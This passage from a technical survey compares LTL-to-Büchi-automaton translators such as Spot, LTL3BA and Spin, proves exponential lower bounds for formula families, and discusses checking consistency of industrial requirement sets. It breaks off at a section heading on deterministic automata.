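The difference comes from the labels on the edges. In most states of the system, a and b are both false. Spot's automaton leaves its initial state only when a is true and b is false, so it usually stays there. The other three can also leave when both are false, which adds many combinations to the product. Blahoudek and colleagues confirmed this by removing a superfluous state from the automaton produced by LTL3BA's deterministic setting. The resulting automaton differs from Spot's only in its more permissive label on the edge out of the initial state, and with it Spin visited 15.6 million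 transitions instead of 2.9 million.

The position of the accepting states also matters because of how Spin looks for accepting cycles. Spin searches the product depth-first, and once it has explored everything reachable from an accepting state, it starts a second search from that state to check whether a path leads back to it. If the initial state is accepting and there is no accepting cycle, Spin may explore the entire product twice.

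For the fairness condition GF a ∧ GF b, LTL3BA and Spot produced three-state automata that differed only in their initial state and in having a and b swapped. On a model of the bakery algorithm, a mutual-exclusion protocol, Spin took 101 seconds with LTL3BA's automaton and 211 seconds with Spot's. The propositions a and b were never true in this model, so each automaton stayed in one state, except perhaps for the first step. The product had 27.5 million states in both cases, essentially the number of system states that Spin explored. The three-state automaton therefore did not triple the size of the product, although it nearly would have with a random system.

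A smaller automaton can even produce a larger product. Blahoudek and colleagues give an example for GF a where removing one of the automaton's three states doubles the product from 3 to 6 states. The system is a loop of three states. With the three-state automaton, the same pair of system and automaton states recurs after one pass around the loop, but with the two-state automaton it takes two passes. With a system of two states, the smaller automaton would give the smaller product.

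Beyond a certain point, reducing the number of states no longer reliably speeds up checking. The best automaton also depends on the purpose. If the system is correct, accepting states should be hard to reach, so that Spin starts fewer second searches. For finding errors, they should be easy to reach and the accepting cycles should be short. These recommendations apply to Spin's search method and may not hold for model checkers that use a different one.

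The experiment mostly compared automata that were already small. It did not include LBT, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of reducing an automaton from 46 states to 4. A reduction of that size could still determine whether a check fits in memory.

### Comparisons after the original benchmark

Blahoudek and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 178 formulas from the same three sources, using newer versions of Spot, LTL3BA and Spin. They allowed 60 seconds per translation and combined each automaton with 100 random systems instead of one. The automata averaged 3.7 states with Spot 1.2.4, 4.5 with LTL3BA and 5.6 with LTL2BA. Spin averaged 10.8 on the 161 formulas it finished. These figures are very close to the first benchmark's, so the results did not depend on the particular random systems or tool versions.

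Using many systems also revealed differences that don't show up in the totals. Spot's products had the fewest transitions overall, but compared with the products from LTL3BA's deterministic setting, they had more transitions for 30 formulas and fewer for 76.

Tools have since moved beyond ordinary Büchi automata. Spot's current documentation lists LTL3TELA (a successor to LTL3BA) and translators from the Owl library among the programs that ltlcross can test. The documentation's worked example compares only Spot, Spin and LBT, with mean automaton sizes of 2.3, 4.0 and 6.7 states on three random formulas and their negations. The sample is far too small to update the 2014 figures, and the example does not show how the newer programs would perform on the 184 formulas.

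State counts have also become less informative because newer translators use more general acceptance conditions. The formula F(G a ∨ GF b) needs only one state with such a condition, but the 2010 tables give an ordinary Büchi automaton with five states for the equivalent formula FG a ∨ GF b. A fair comparison therefore has to report the acceptance condition along with the number of states, or measure the complete check.

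For the most common specifications, no later translator can produce smaller ordinary Büchi automata than the 2014 results. The negation of a global absence requirement is F p, whose smallest automaton has two states. A one-state automaton would need a loop on letters without p, since p may not hold at first, and would then also accept a sequence in which p never holds. The negations of global universality and response need two states for similar reasons. Better translators can still reduce the automata for rarer templates and for formulas that fit no template.

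## Formulas whose automata do grow exponentially

A better translator cannot help if even the smallest automaton for a formula is exponentially large. Some such formulas are short and express ordinary requirements. Whether they cause trouble in model checking depends mostly on whether the tool has to translate the formula or its negation.

### Goals in any order

Suppose a scheduler must finish n tasks in any order, and pᵢ means "task i finishes in this step". The requirement is

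F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ.

The formula's size is 3n − 1, so it grows linearly with the number of tasks, n. An automaton for it can have one state for each set of tasks finished so far, which gives 2^n states. No smaller automaton exists, even a nondeterministic one.

The proof is easiest to follow with two tasks. An execution consists of a first step and a continuation, which is everything after that step. For each combination of the two, the table shows whether both tasks get finished.

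| First step | Later, tasks 1 and 2 finish | Later, only task 2 finishes | Later, only task 1 finishes | Later, nothing finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task finishes | yes | no | no | no |
| Task 1 finishes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Task 2 finishes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both tasks finish | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The diagonal pairs each first step with the continuation that finishes exactly the missing tasks. The automaton must accept these four executions, so each has an accepting run. Suppose the runs for the second and third rows were in the same state after the first step. The automaton could then follow the second row's run for one step and continue with the third row's run. This combined run would be accepting, because acceptance depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often. The automaton would therefore wrongly accept an execution in which task 1 finishes twice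 and task 2 never does.

The same argument works for n tasks:

1. For each set S of tasks, take a prefix of one step in which exactly the tasks in S finish.
2. Take a continuation in which exactly the other tasks finish in the next step, and nothing happens after that. The whole execution satisfies the formula, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. Note the state of this run after the prefix.
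3. Suppose that two different sets S and T lead to the same state. One of the sets contains a task that the other lacks. Call the sets S and T in such a way that T contains task i and S does not.
4. Combine the prefix for S with the continuation for T. The automaton accepts this execution, but task i finishes neither in the prefix nor in the continuation. This is a contradiction.

Different sets therefore lead to different states, and there are 2^n sets. *A lower bound technique for the size of nondeterministic finite automata* (Glaister and Shallit, 1996) gives a general theorem of this kind for automata that read finite words.

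| Tasks | Formula size | States for the formula | States for its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 29 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 59 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

The automata are large because the tasks can finish in any order. If the order is fixed, the requirement is F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ … F pₙ)), which also has size 3n − 1. Its automaton only has to record how far the sequence has progressed, so n + 1 states are enough. For ten tasks, that is 11 states instead of 1,024.

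### What negation changes

The negation of the scheduler's requirement says that at least one task never finishes:

G ¬p₁ ∨ G ¬p₂ ∨ … ∨ G ¬pₙ.

This has the same form as G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ in the section on translators, so an automaton that guesses which task never finishes needs at most n + 1 states.

Model checking translates the negation of the formula, so checking that a system finishes all its tasks needs only a small automaton. With 20 tasks and a system of a million states, the product has at most 21 million states. It could have about a trillion if the model checker translated the formula itself. An engineer can also check each task separately, and then every automaton has a single state.

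A formula can also have a small automaton while its negation has a large one. "At least one of ten servers never fails" is G ¬f₁ ∨ … ∨ G ¬f₁₀, where fᵢ means that server i fails. The automaton for this formula has 11 states, but the model checker needs the automaton for the negation, "every server fails at some point", which has 1,024. The requirement is short and realistic, and an engineer cannot split it into ten separate checks because no particular server has to survive. If a formula requires both that ten tasks finish and that at least one of ten servers survives, the automata for the formula and its negation each need at least 1,024 states.

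Some applications require an automaton for the formula itself, not its negation. *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2010), for example, describes a method that searches for a robot path satisfying a formula. It calls the automaton's exponential size "in practice not restrictive" because the formulas are typically quite small. But "visit these ten rooms in any order" has size 29 and needs 1,024 states, so a short formula can still have a large automaton. (A robot cannot be in two rooms at once, but the proof still works if the prefix visits the rooms in S one after another.) Assumptions about the environment are also translated without negation, because the model checker negates only the requirement.

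Another such use is testing whether any execution could satisfy a formula, which helps to find mistakes in specifications. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, compared translators on this problem and included the formula F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ. For n = 8, Spot produced an automaton with 258 states, two more than the minimum, in under a second. Spin then took 42 seconds to search it. For n = 9, Spot's automaton had 514 states, and Spin crashed while compiling it. None of the translators that list states one by one got beyond n = 10.

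The 1999 survey has 12 global existence requirements, which have the form F P. None of its eight patterns joins several goals in one formula or requires that one of several things never happen, so formulas of either shape could only be among the 44 specifications that matched no pattern. Some authors may also have split a list of goals into separate specifications.

### Fixed delays

A fixed delay requires something to happen an exact number of steps after each request. For a delay of k steps, the formula is

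G(p → X^k q),

where X^k stands for k copies of X. Its size is k + 4.

An answer at one step does not satisfy a request made a step later, so the automaton must record whether p was true at each of the last k steps, which takes 2^k states. The proof by prefixes and continuations applies again. For each set S of positions from 1 to k, the prefix has k steps, with p true exactly at the positions in S. In the continuation, p is always false and q is true exactly k steps after each position in S. If two different sets led to the same state, the automaton would accept an execution in which some request has no answer at the right time.

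The negation is F(p ∧ X^k ¬q). Its automaton guesses one request that will go unanswered, counts k steps and checks that q is false. It needs k + 2 states, with one for waiting, k for counting and one for the time after the violation. For a delay of 10 steps, the formula's automaton needs 1,024 states and the negation's needs 12. For 20 steps, they need 1,048,576 and 22.

Lecture slides from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, give a textbook example with the same structure, in which executions begin with a block of n letters followed by an exact copy of it. The formulas describing these executions have polynomial length, but every Büchi automaton for them has at least 2^n states, because its state after the first block must record all n letters. With one proposition, an automaton for the negation needs at most 3n + 1 states. It guesses one letter whose copy differs,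 stores that letter and counts n steps.

The 1999 survey counted eight response requirements of the form "S at the very next step". These have k = 1, so the formula needs two states and its negation three. Longer fixed delays are natural for hardware pipelines, where a result appears a known number of clock cycles after the instruction. Requirements with such delays take little computation to check because the model checker negates them. It does not negate an assumption such as "the memory returns data exactly ten cycles after each read", so the assumption's automaton grows exponentially with the delay. The 36 assumptions about input bits in the Liberouter project caused similar exponential growth because, although the delay was only one step, there were many bits to remember.

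### Deadlines

A deadline allows the answer to come at any time within k steps. In LTL this is

G(p → (q ∨ X(q ∨ X(q ∨ …)))),

with k copies of X. The formula is longer than the one for a fixed delay, with size 3k + 4, but its automaton is far smaller. One answer settles every open request at once, so only the oldest matters. The automaton has one state for "no open request" and k states for the age of the oldest one. The negation needs k + 2 states, as with a fixed delay.

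Suppose an alarm must sound within 100 milliseconds of a fault, and each step of the model lasts one millisecond. The table compares this with a requirement that the alarm sound exactly 100 milliseconds after each fault.

| Requirement | Formula size | States for the formula | States for its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 steps | 304 | 101 | 102 |
| After exactly 100 steps | 104 | 2^100, or about 10^30 | 102 |

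As with the cycle ranges in hardware assertions, the automaton grows linearly with the size of the LTL formula but exponentially with the number of digits in the time limit. A limit of 1,000 milliseconds needs 1,002 states, and a limit of 10,000 milliseconds needs 10,002.

The length of a step matters just as much. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the same alarm requirement needs 12 states, and with steps of one microsecond it needs 100,002. An engineer can often avoid a large automaton by choosing the coarsest step that still captures the behaviour. A symbolic model checker is less sensitive to the limit, because it can encode 102 states with seven Boolean variables.

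Of the formula families in this section that can produce large automata, only deadlines are common in the industrial collections, and they occurred in all five Bosch projects. The requirement that the infrared lamps be on within 10 seconds needs an automaton with 1,002 states at 10 milliseconds per step, and the medical sensor network's 250-millisecond limit needs one with 252 states at one millisecond per step. These automata are large compared with the two-state automaton for an ordinary response requirement, but a translator can build them.

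### Known minimum sizes as a test for translators

Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński (2009), in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, calculated the smallest possible automata for several families of formulas and compared them with the output of LTL2BA and Spot. This showed how far each tool was from the optimum, whereas most comparisons of translators only show which tool does better.

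They show that if a formula requires k independent sequences of events, with lengths n₁ to nₖ and each in its own order, the smallest automaton has (n₁ + 1) · (n₂ + 1) · … · (nₖ + 1) states. It needs this many because it must record the progress of each sequence separately. In the scheduler's requirement, every sequence has length 1, so the smallest automaton has 2^k states.

Making the sequences longer therefore adds far fewer states than adding more sequences. Two sequences of 20 events need 441 states, while five sequences of three events need 1,024, even though the formula for the five short ones is less than half as long (size 44 against 119). The automaton for the negation is again small because it only has to guess which sequence will remain incomplete. It needs at most 41 states for the two long sequences and 16 for the five short ones.

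The same product formula applies if each sequence is replaced by "pᵢ is true nᵢ times in a row at some point". For instance, F(p₁ ∧ X p₁) ∧ … ∧ F(pₖ ∧ X pₖ) needs 3^k states, because each proposition either has already been true twice in a row or has a current streak of zero or one.

For their tests, Cichoń and colleagues used five families with n from 1 to 20 and allowed 24 hours per formula.

| Family | Smallest automaton | LTL2BA | Spot |
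|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordered sequences of n events | (n + 1)² | Too large: 25 states instead of 16 for n = 3 | Too large: 31 states instead of 16 for n = 3 |
| p and q each true n times in a row, nested form | (n + 1)² | Optimal, but crashed for n = 11 and 13 | Optimal, at most 5.4 seconds |
| The same requirement, written out | (n + 1)² | Optimal up to n = 19, which took 15 hours | Optimal, at most 5.4 seconds |
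| GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ | n + 1 | Optimal up to n = 11, which took 3.2 hours | Optimal up to n = 18, which took 20 minutes |
| FG p₁ ∨ … ∨ FG pₙ | n + 1 | Optimal, almost instant | Optimal, almost instant |

The second and third rows contain logically equivalent formulas. For n = 3, the nested form begins F(p ∧ X(p ∧ X p)) and the written-out form begins F(p ∧ X p ∧ XX p). For n = 19, LTL2BA took 0.11 seconds on one form and 15 hours on the other, and both automata had 400 states. Spot rewrote the formula first and took about four seconds on each.

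Both tools also had trouble with the fourth family, although its automata are tiny. LTL2BA found no answer within a day for n = 12, where 13 states are enough, and Spot crashed at n = 19. These failures came from how the tools worked, not from the formulas.

Five years later, Duret-Lutz reported that Spot 1.0 and LTL3BA both translated all 100 formulas into automata of the minimum size. The whole set took LTL3BA 77 seconds and Spot 150 seconds, down from 562 seconds with Spot 0.8.3. Most of the time went into the family GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ, whose n = 20 formula alone took Spot 90 seconds. No formula in the other four families took more than 1.7 seconds.

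Cichoń and colleagues say that all these formulas are widely used in verification and that they had used them to verify distributed protocols, but they give no counts. The 1999 survey contained nine chain requirements and Scania's documents contained eight, but the chain patterns describe one connected sequence, not several independent ones. No pattern requires a streak of n steps at an unspecified time. Spot's *genltl*, which generates test formulas, lists these families as scalable patterns, separately from the 55 templates of Dwyer and colleagues, and the documentation of Spot 2.14.5 still includes them. The families remain useful as tests whether or not engineers write them often, though engineers clearly do use the GF family for fairness.

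### Fairness conditions: few states, many letters

GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ requires each of n events to occur infinitely often. It is the scheduler's requirement with a G in front of each part, but its automaton needs only n + 1 states instead of 2^n. The automaton waits for p₁, then for p₂, and so on, and starts again after pₙ. It can ignore a p₂ that occurs while it is waiting for p₁, because p₂ has to occur again. The scheduler's automaton must record each finished task immediately, because a task may finish only once.

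The negation, FG ¬p₁ ∨ … ∨ FG ¬pₙ, also needs n + 1 states. A fairness condition therefore needs only a small automaton, whether it is a requirement or an assumption.

The number of letters is still 2^n. For n = 20, the automaton has 21 states and 41 edges, but those edges represent about 22 million transitions. A program that stores each transition separately would have difficulty handling that many. A model checker usually doesn't need to store them separately, because each state of the system determines one letter, and the checker only has to test whether the one event that matters in the automaton's current state has occurred.

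These formulas are harder for translators than for model checkers. The generalised automaton has only one state, but it has a separate loop for each combination of marks, which makes 1,048,576 loops for n = 20. This probably explains much of the time the translators took. Duret-Lutz found that Spot spent 40% of its 90 seconds converting the generalised automaton to an ordinary one.

Formulas of this shape occur in practice. Sherman and Pnueli assumed that every process keeps taking steps, and the 1999 survey contained 13 specifications of the form "infinitely often P". A system with 20 processes that must all keep running is plausible, so the faster translation had a practical benefit.

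### Binary counters

Rozier and Vardi also wrote formulas that describe an n-bit counter. They meant these to be hard, because they considered the formulas in earlier comparisons of translators too small to be a challenge. Each formula uses two propositions. The marker m is true at the first step of each block of n steps, and b gives the bits of the current number, least significant first. For n = 3, the blocks are 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011 and 111, and then the count starts again.

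The formula is a conjunction of four rules:

- The marker is true at the first step and then at every n-th step.
- The first n bits are all 0.
- If the first bit of a block is 0, it is 1 in the next block, and the other bits stay the same.
- If the first bit of a block is 1, all bits up to and including the first 0 change in the next block, and the rest stay the same.

Each rule compares a bit with the one n steps later, which takes n copies of X. The formula's most compact form with two propositions has size 16n + 66.

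Exactly one execution satisfies the n-bit counter formula, and it repeats only after 2^n blocks of n steps, so the smallest automaton is a loop with n · 2^n states. A smaller automaton would be in the same state at two different points of the cycle, so it could jump from the first point to the second and accept an execution in which the counter skips steps. Rozier and Vardi give the minimum as n · 2^n + 1 because they count a separate initial state.

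| Bits | Formula size | States |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114 | 24 |
| 5 | 146 | 160 |
| 10 | 226 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 386 | 20,971,520 |

The formulas are much longer than most real requirements, and the exponential growth becomes severe only beyond about ten bits. With up to four bits, the automaton has fewer states than the formula has symbols.

Most translators in Rozier and Vardi's experiments failed well before that. With a limit of four hours per formula, they generally timed out or crashed before n = 10, and only a few got past n = 8. Performance dropped sharply once automata had more than about 1,000 states. Spot was the only translator that came close to the symbolic model checkers CadenceSMV and NuSMV, and it beat them on a version of the counter with a third proposition for the carry bit. The third symbolic tool, SAL-SMC, stopped at n = 8.

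Duret-Lutz repeated the test with later versions of Spot, LTL2BA and LTL3BA, and a limit of 15 minutes. Other tools could not translate the four-bit counter in that time, and some failed even with one bit. Simplifying the formula first only made translation slower, because the rules contain nothing redundant. Faster translators can handle more bits, but any program that lists all the states must produce at least n · 2^n of them.

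An engineer verifying a real counter would not face this growth, because the model checker would translate the negation, "the counter makes a mistake", and that automaton only has to find one broken rule. It can guess which bit will be wrong, work out from the earlier bits of the block what that bit's next value should be, and check it n steps later. This takes a number of states linear in n.

None of the patterns in the 1999 survey describes a counter step by step. In the industrial projects, counters are part of the system, as in Liberouter, or part of the verification code, as with the durations in FRET. An n-bit counter still has 2^n values when it is part of the system, but the exponential growth is then in the system's state space instead of the formula's automaton.

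## Many requirements at once

In *Symbolic LTL Compilation for Model Checking*, Rozier and Vardi argued for testing translators on larger formulas than usual because real specifications typically consist of many temporal properties, and some execution should satisfy all of them together. Even if each requirement has a tiny automaton, the automaton for the whole set could be very large.

How much the automata grow depends on the task. To verify a system, a model checker needs automata for the negated requirements, and their sizes only add up. Including assumptions about the environment or checking requirements for conflicts involves conjunctions, for which the sizes can multiply.

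### Verifying a system

A system meets a set of requirements g₁, …, gₙ if it meets each of them, so a model checker can verify them one at a time. If an engineer prefers a single check, the tool negates the conjunction:

¬(g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ≡ ¬g₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬gₙ.

An automaton for this disjunction can consist of the separate automata plus a new initial state, which has a copy of every transition that leaves their initial states. The first transition is then a nondeterministic choice of which requirement to check for a violation.

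Suppose a specification has 50 requirements, and each requirement and each negation has a three-state automaton. The automaton for the negated conjunction then has at most 50 · 3 + 1 = 151 states. An automaton for the conjunction itself would have to follow all 50 requirements at once, so each of its states would combine one state from each of the 50 automata. This gives a bound of 3^50, or about 7 × 10²³, states.

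| Automaton | States | Product with a system of a million states |
|---|---|---|
| One negated requirement | 3 | at most 3 million |
| The negated conjunction | at most 151 | at most 151 million |
| The conjunction itself | up to 7 × 10²³ | far too large to build |

Checking the requirements separately takes the least memory because the tool stores only one small product at a time, although it must explore the system 50 times. The number of requirements is therefore not a serious obstacle to verification. Rozier and Vardi made a similar distinction in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* (2011). They expected much larger formulas in satisfiability checking, which must consider the conjunction of the properties, and noted that in model checking the system can be far larger than the automaton.

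### Assumptions about the environment

Many requirements hold only under assumptions about the environment. If A is the conjunction of all these assumptions, the engineer checks A → g for each requirement g. The tool translates the negation, A ∧ ¬g, which contains the assumptions un-negated. Checking the 50 requirements separately doesn't shrink this part of the formula, because each check still includes all of A.

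The cost depends on what kind of assumptions they are:

- **Invariants**, such as "two input signals are never on together". Each has the form G r, where r is a condition on a single state, and needs one state. Any number of them together still needs only one, because G r₁ ∧ … ∧ G rₙ is equivalent to G(r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₙ).
- **Fairness conditions**, such as "process i keeps taking steps". A conjunction of n conditions GF pᵢ needs n + 1 states.
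- **Response assumptions**, such as "component i answers every request". A conjunction of n formulas G(pᵢ → F qᵢ), each with its own signals, needs at least 2^n states.

The proof for response assumptions is the same as for the scheduler that must finish its tasks in any order. Here the prefix is one step in which exactly the components in some set S receive requests. In the continuation, these components answer and nothing else happens.

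Ten response assumptions thus require at least 1,024 states, even if the requirement is trivial. Assuming GF qᵢ instead reduces this to 11, but this assumption is stronger because it requires every component to keep answering even if it receives no more requests. The check would then leave out executions in which an idle component stays silent, and could miss errors in them.

Gastin and Oddoux tested their translator LTL2BA on formulas with n fairness assumptions and one response requirement:

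¬((GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ) → G(q → F r)).

An ordinary Büchi automaton for this formula needs at most n + 2 states. Spin's trouble with five or more fairness conditions therefore came from its translation method, not the size of the final automaton. It is not unusual for a system to have five processes that must all keep running, so engineers could easily have run into this problem in 2001.

### Looking for conflicts between requirements

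Engineers can check requirements for conflicts before there is a system to verify. A set of requirements is consistent if at least one execution satisfies all of them, that is, if their conjunction is satisfiable. Synthesis needs a stronger condition, which is that some controller can meet the requirements whatever its environment does.

Checking pairs of requirements is not enough. Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals*, give an example from the controller of a robot arm:

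- Whenever the arm is moving, its first joint turns faster than 15.5 degrees per second.
- Whenever the proximity sensor detects an object closer than 20 cm, the joint turns at no more than 10 degrees per second.
- At some point, the arm is moving and the sensor reads 10 cm.

Any two of these can hold together, but all three cannot. The researchers added the rule about the minimum speed and the one about the 10 cm reading to see whether a tool would find the conflict.

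The automaton for a whole set of requirements grows in the same way as one for assumptions. A thousand invariants need one state, while 50 independent response requirements need at least 2^50, or about 10¹⁵. Even then, the set may be easy to check for consistency. If two groups of requirements share no propositions, a tool can find an execution for each group and combine the two step by step. The 50 response requirements are therefore consistent if each is satisfiable on its own. Only requirements linked through shared propositions have to be checked together.

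Business processes provide another example of large conjunctions. Declare, a language for modelling such processes, describes a process by a list of constraints instead of a flowchart. One constraint might be "an invoice eventually follows every order", and employees may do the work in any sequence that satisfies the whole list. Software that guides a running process needs an automaton for the conjunction to determine which activities are still allowed. The automaton reads finite sequences because every run of the process ends.

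The automaton for a model with 30 such response constraints on 60 different activities needs at least 2^30 states, or about a billion. If the same activity answered all 30, two states would be enough, because the automaton would only have to record whether that activity is still due. The number of constraints is therefore a poor guide to the size of the automaton.

### Avionics requirements at Honeywell

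The clearest industrial example of a conjunction that was difficult to translate is in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* by Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015), who worked with Honeywell on a tool that finds every minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is an inconsistent set of requirements that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Ten requirements have 1,023 non-empty subsets, but the tool usually doesn't have to test them all, because every subset of a consistent set is consistent and every set that contains an inconsistent set is inconsistent. The tool starts with the complete set and the single requirements, and works towards the sets of intermediate size.

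The tool also looks for redundant requirements, which follow from some of the others. It tests each requirement by negating it and checking whether the negation contradicts the others. Ten requirements give 5,120 combinations to check.

For each test, the tool translated a conjunction into a Büchi automaton, and this translation became the bottleneck. The original version used the translator from the model checker DiVinE, which was fast enough for the small formulas common in software verification but could not handle the conjunctions. Replacing it with Spot sped up the process by several orders of magnitude on larger sets of requirements. Barnat and colleagues explain that the tool doesn't combine the automata it has already built because their sizes would multiply and the translator could not simplify the conjunction as a whole.

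The researchers used Spot to check four sets of requirements. Three came from real avionics systems, and the fourth, Lift, was a toy model that Honeywell used to try out tools.

| Set | Requirements | Consistency check in seconds | Redundancy check in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoterCore | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AGS | 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Lift | 10 | 73.6 | 9,460.5 |
| pbit | 10 | 210,879 | too slow to complete |

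All four sets were consistent. Checking pbit took 59 hours and 22.6 GB of memory. Once a complete set is shown to be consistent, few other sets are left to test, so most of the 59 hours probably went into translating the conjunction of all ten requirements.

Lift also has ten requirements, but its check took just over a minute. The pbit requirements were harder to check because they were complex and some specified precise times, which the tool had to write out step by step in plain LTL. The longest requirements in the study had as many as 100 operators. Conjunctions of deadlines can produce especially large automata. A deadline of ten steps needs an automaton with 11 states, and a conjunction of ten such independent deadlines may need up to 11^10 states, or about 26 billion.

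Pbit shows that the exponential can matter in practice. Engineers wrote its requirements for a real system, there were only ten, and Spot was among the best translators available. Because the requirements are confidential, nobody outside the project can tell whether a different formulation would have avoided the problem. Barnat and colleagues admit that ten requirements hardly demonstrate industrial scale (the largest Bosch set had 81), and they suggest dividing larger collections by hand.

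Engineers also learn little from consistency if the requirements can be satisfied only when nothing happens. Barnat and colleagues give the example of G(a → X a) and G(a → X ¬a), which are consistent only because the signal a may never occur. To detect this, an engineer can add the requirement that a occurs in at least one execution. Such additions don't all have to hold in the same execution, so the tool can test each one separately with the original requirements. The extra work grows in proportion to the number of additions.

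### The robot controller

The robot arm had many more requirements than pbit, but checking them was far quicker. Narizzano and colleagues wrote 75 requirements for a controller that picks up an object, drops it into a bucket and stops if the arm collides with something. Using the symbolic model checker NuSMV on a PC with 8 GB of memory, they found the requirements consistent in 37.1 seconds. They then added six faults, one at a time, and NuSMV detected each in 1.7 to 50.4 seconds. It took 25.6 seconds to detect the conflict over the joint's speed.

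A consistency check that treated "speed > 15.5" and "speed ≤ 10" as unrelated propositions would miss the conflict between them. Narizzano and colleagues therefore collect every threshold with which the requirements compare a number. For each threshold, they introduce one Boolean variable for "equal to the threshold" and one for the range just below it. For each pair of these variables, they add a rule that both cannot be true at once. A number with three thresholds needs six variables and 15 such rules. The rules are invariants, so they make the formula much longer without adding states to its automaton.

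The kinds of requirements probably explain much of the good result. Of the 75 requirements, 29 follow the "invariant" pattern, which with global scope is G(p → q), and another 26 require that something not happen. Only 16 are existence, response or response-chain requirements, which make the automaton keep track of an event that is still to come. If these 16 were independent, a translator that lists states would still need at least 2^16 = 65,536 states, but NuSMV doesn't have to list them.

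Randomly generated requirements were much harder. Narizzano and colleagues generated 320 random sets of 8 to 64 requirements. NuSMV ran on a more powerful computer but solved only 77 of the sets (24%) within ten minutes each. The generator chose each scope with equal probability, so only about a fifth of the requirements had global scope, compared with 79% in the 1999 survey.

The same experiments included much larger random sets, with up to 1,920 requirements. The solver Aalta checked some of these in less than 500 seconds. These figures are less reliable than the result for the robot. In the solver's formula, as printed, the requirements have to hold only *if* the rules about thresholds hold. A solver could therefore satisfy the formula by breaking one of the rules, which would make the problem easier than a real consistency check. The robot result doesn't have this problem, because NuSMV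 treated the rules as fixed constraints.

### Describing the automaton without listing its states

As with the Liberouter assumptions, a symbolic model checker can describe an automaton by Boolean variables, one for each proposition and one for each subformula that begins with X or is an until-formula. Rozier and Vardi explain the standard rules that connect these variables. For F q, the additional variable e means "F q will hold at the next step", and there are three rules:

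1. F q holds now if q ∨ e is true.
2. e is true now exactly if q ∨ e is true at the next step.
3. Infinitely often, either F q is false or q is true.

The third rule excludes executions that keep postponing q forever.

Fifty independent response requirements contain 100 propositions and 100 temporal operators, so 200 Boolean variables are enough to describe an automaton with at least 2^50 states. Because the number of variables is linear in the length of the formula, a tool can write down the encoding almost immediately, but it must still search for an input that the automaton accepts. Rozier and Vardi note that explicit tools, which list the states, do most of their work constructing the automaton, while symbolic tools do most of theirs in this search. The exponential growth can therefore reappear during the search.

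In their 2007 experiments, Rozier and Vardi found symbolic tools clearly better than explicit ones for satisfiability checking. The symbolic tools used binary decision diagrams, whose size depends heavily on the order of the variables, and finding the best order is NP-hard. For the 2011 paper, they compared 30 combinations of encodings and variable orders on 60,000 random formulas and 13 families of formulas that can be scaled to any length. No combination was best for all of them, and simple statistics such as the number of operators did not predict which would work best. Their tool PANDA therefore runs several combinations in parallel and stops as soon as one finishes.

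This gave large gains for some formulas. On one family of binary counters, the model checker CadenceSMV handled up to 10,240 states with its own encoding before running out of memory, compared with 491,520 for PANDA. On some other families, CadenceSMV's running time grew exponentially with the number of propositions, while PANDA's did not.

### Building only the states that are needed

Another approach is to build states one at a time and stop as soon as the answer is known. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *SAT-Based Explicit LTL Reasoning*, did this in version 2.0 of Aalta with the help of a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be true. The method works as follows:

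1. Apply the expansion laws, as a tableau does, until every until-formula is behind an X.
2. Treat each formula that begins with X as if it were a proposition, and ask the SAT solver for values that make the whole formula true.
3. These values determine the current letter and what must hold at the next step. Repeat the procedure for the next step.
4. Stop if the steps form a loop in which no until-formula is postponed forever. The execution that follows this loop satisfies the formula.

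The solver may need only a few states of an automaton that would be too large to build in full if the requirements are consistent, but it has to rule out every possibility if they are inconsistent. Aalta speeds this up by using a SAT solver to find which pending formulas contradict each other, so that it can exclude many states at once. Without such shortcuts, Aalta 2.0 was no better than version 1.2, which used a tableau.

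Li and colleagues compared Aalta with several other solvers, including nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. The table shows how many formulas four of the solvers could decide.

| Solver | Satisfiable formulas decided | Unsatisfiable formulas decided |
|---|---|---|
| Aalta 2.0 | 6,750 | 617 |
| nuXmv with IC3 | 6,700 | 620 |
| nuXmv with bounded model checking | 6,714 | 356 |
| Aalta 1.2 | 6,689 | 309 |

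The four solvers differ by less than 1% in how many satisfiable formulas they decided, but the best decided twice as many unsatisfiable formulas as the worst. For some methods, showing that requirements conflict is much harder than finding an execution that satisfies them. An engineer whose tool runs out of time doesn't know whether the requirements conflict.

IC3 is an algorithm that proves invariants with a SAT solver. To use it for LTL, a tool must reduce a question about infinite executions to questions about finite ones. Bombardelli and colleagues describe two ways of doing this for systems with finitely many states. One stores a copy of a state and checks whether an execution can return to it after passing an accepting state, which would complete an accepting cycle. The other looks for a number k such that no execution passes accepting states more than k times. If such a k exists, no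 execution is accepting, and the requirements conflict. The tool tries increasing values of k, using an ordinary invariant check for each.

Spot's satisfiability test now also creates states on demand. This helps most when the requirements are consistent and the search soon finds an accepting cycle. If the requirements conflict, Spot may still have to create every reachable state.

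## When the automaton must be deterministic

A model checker or a satisfiability test only has to find one accepting run, so a nondeterministic automaton is enough. Calculating a probability, building a controller and monitoring a running system all require following an execution without knowing how it will continue, so they usually need a deterministic automaton. A deterministic automaton has exactly one run for each execution and can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic one.

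### Why guessing fails

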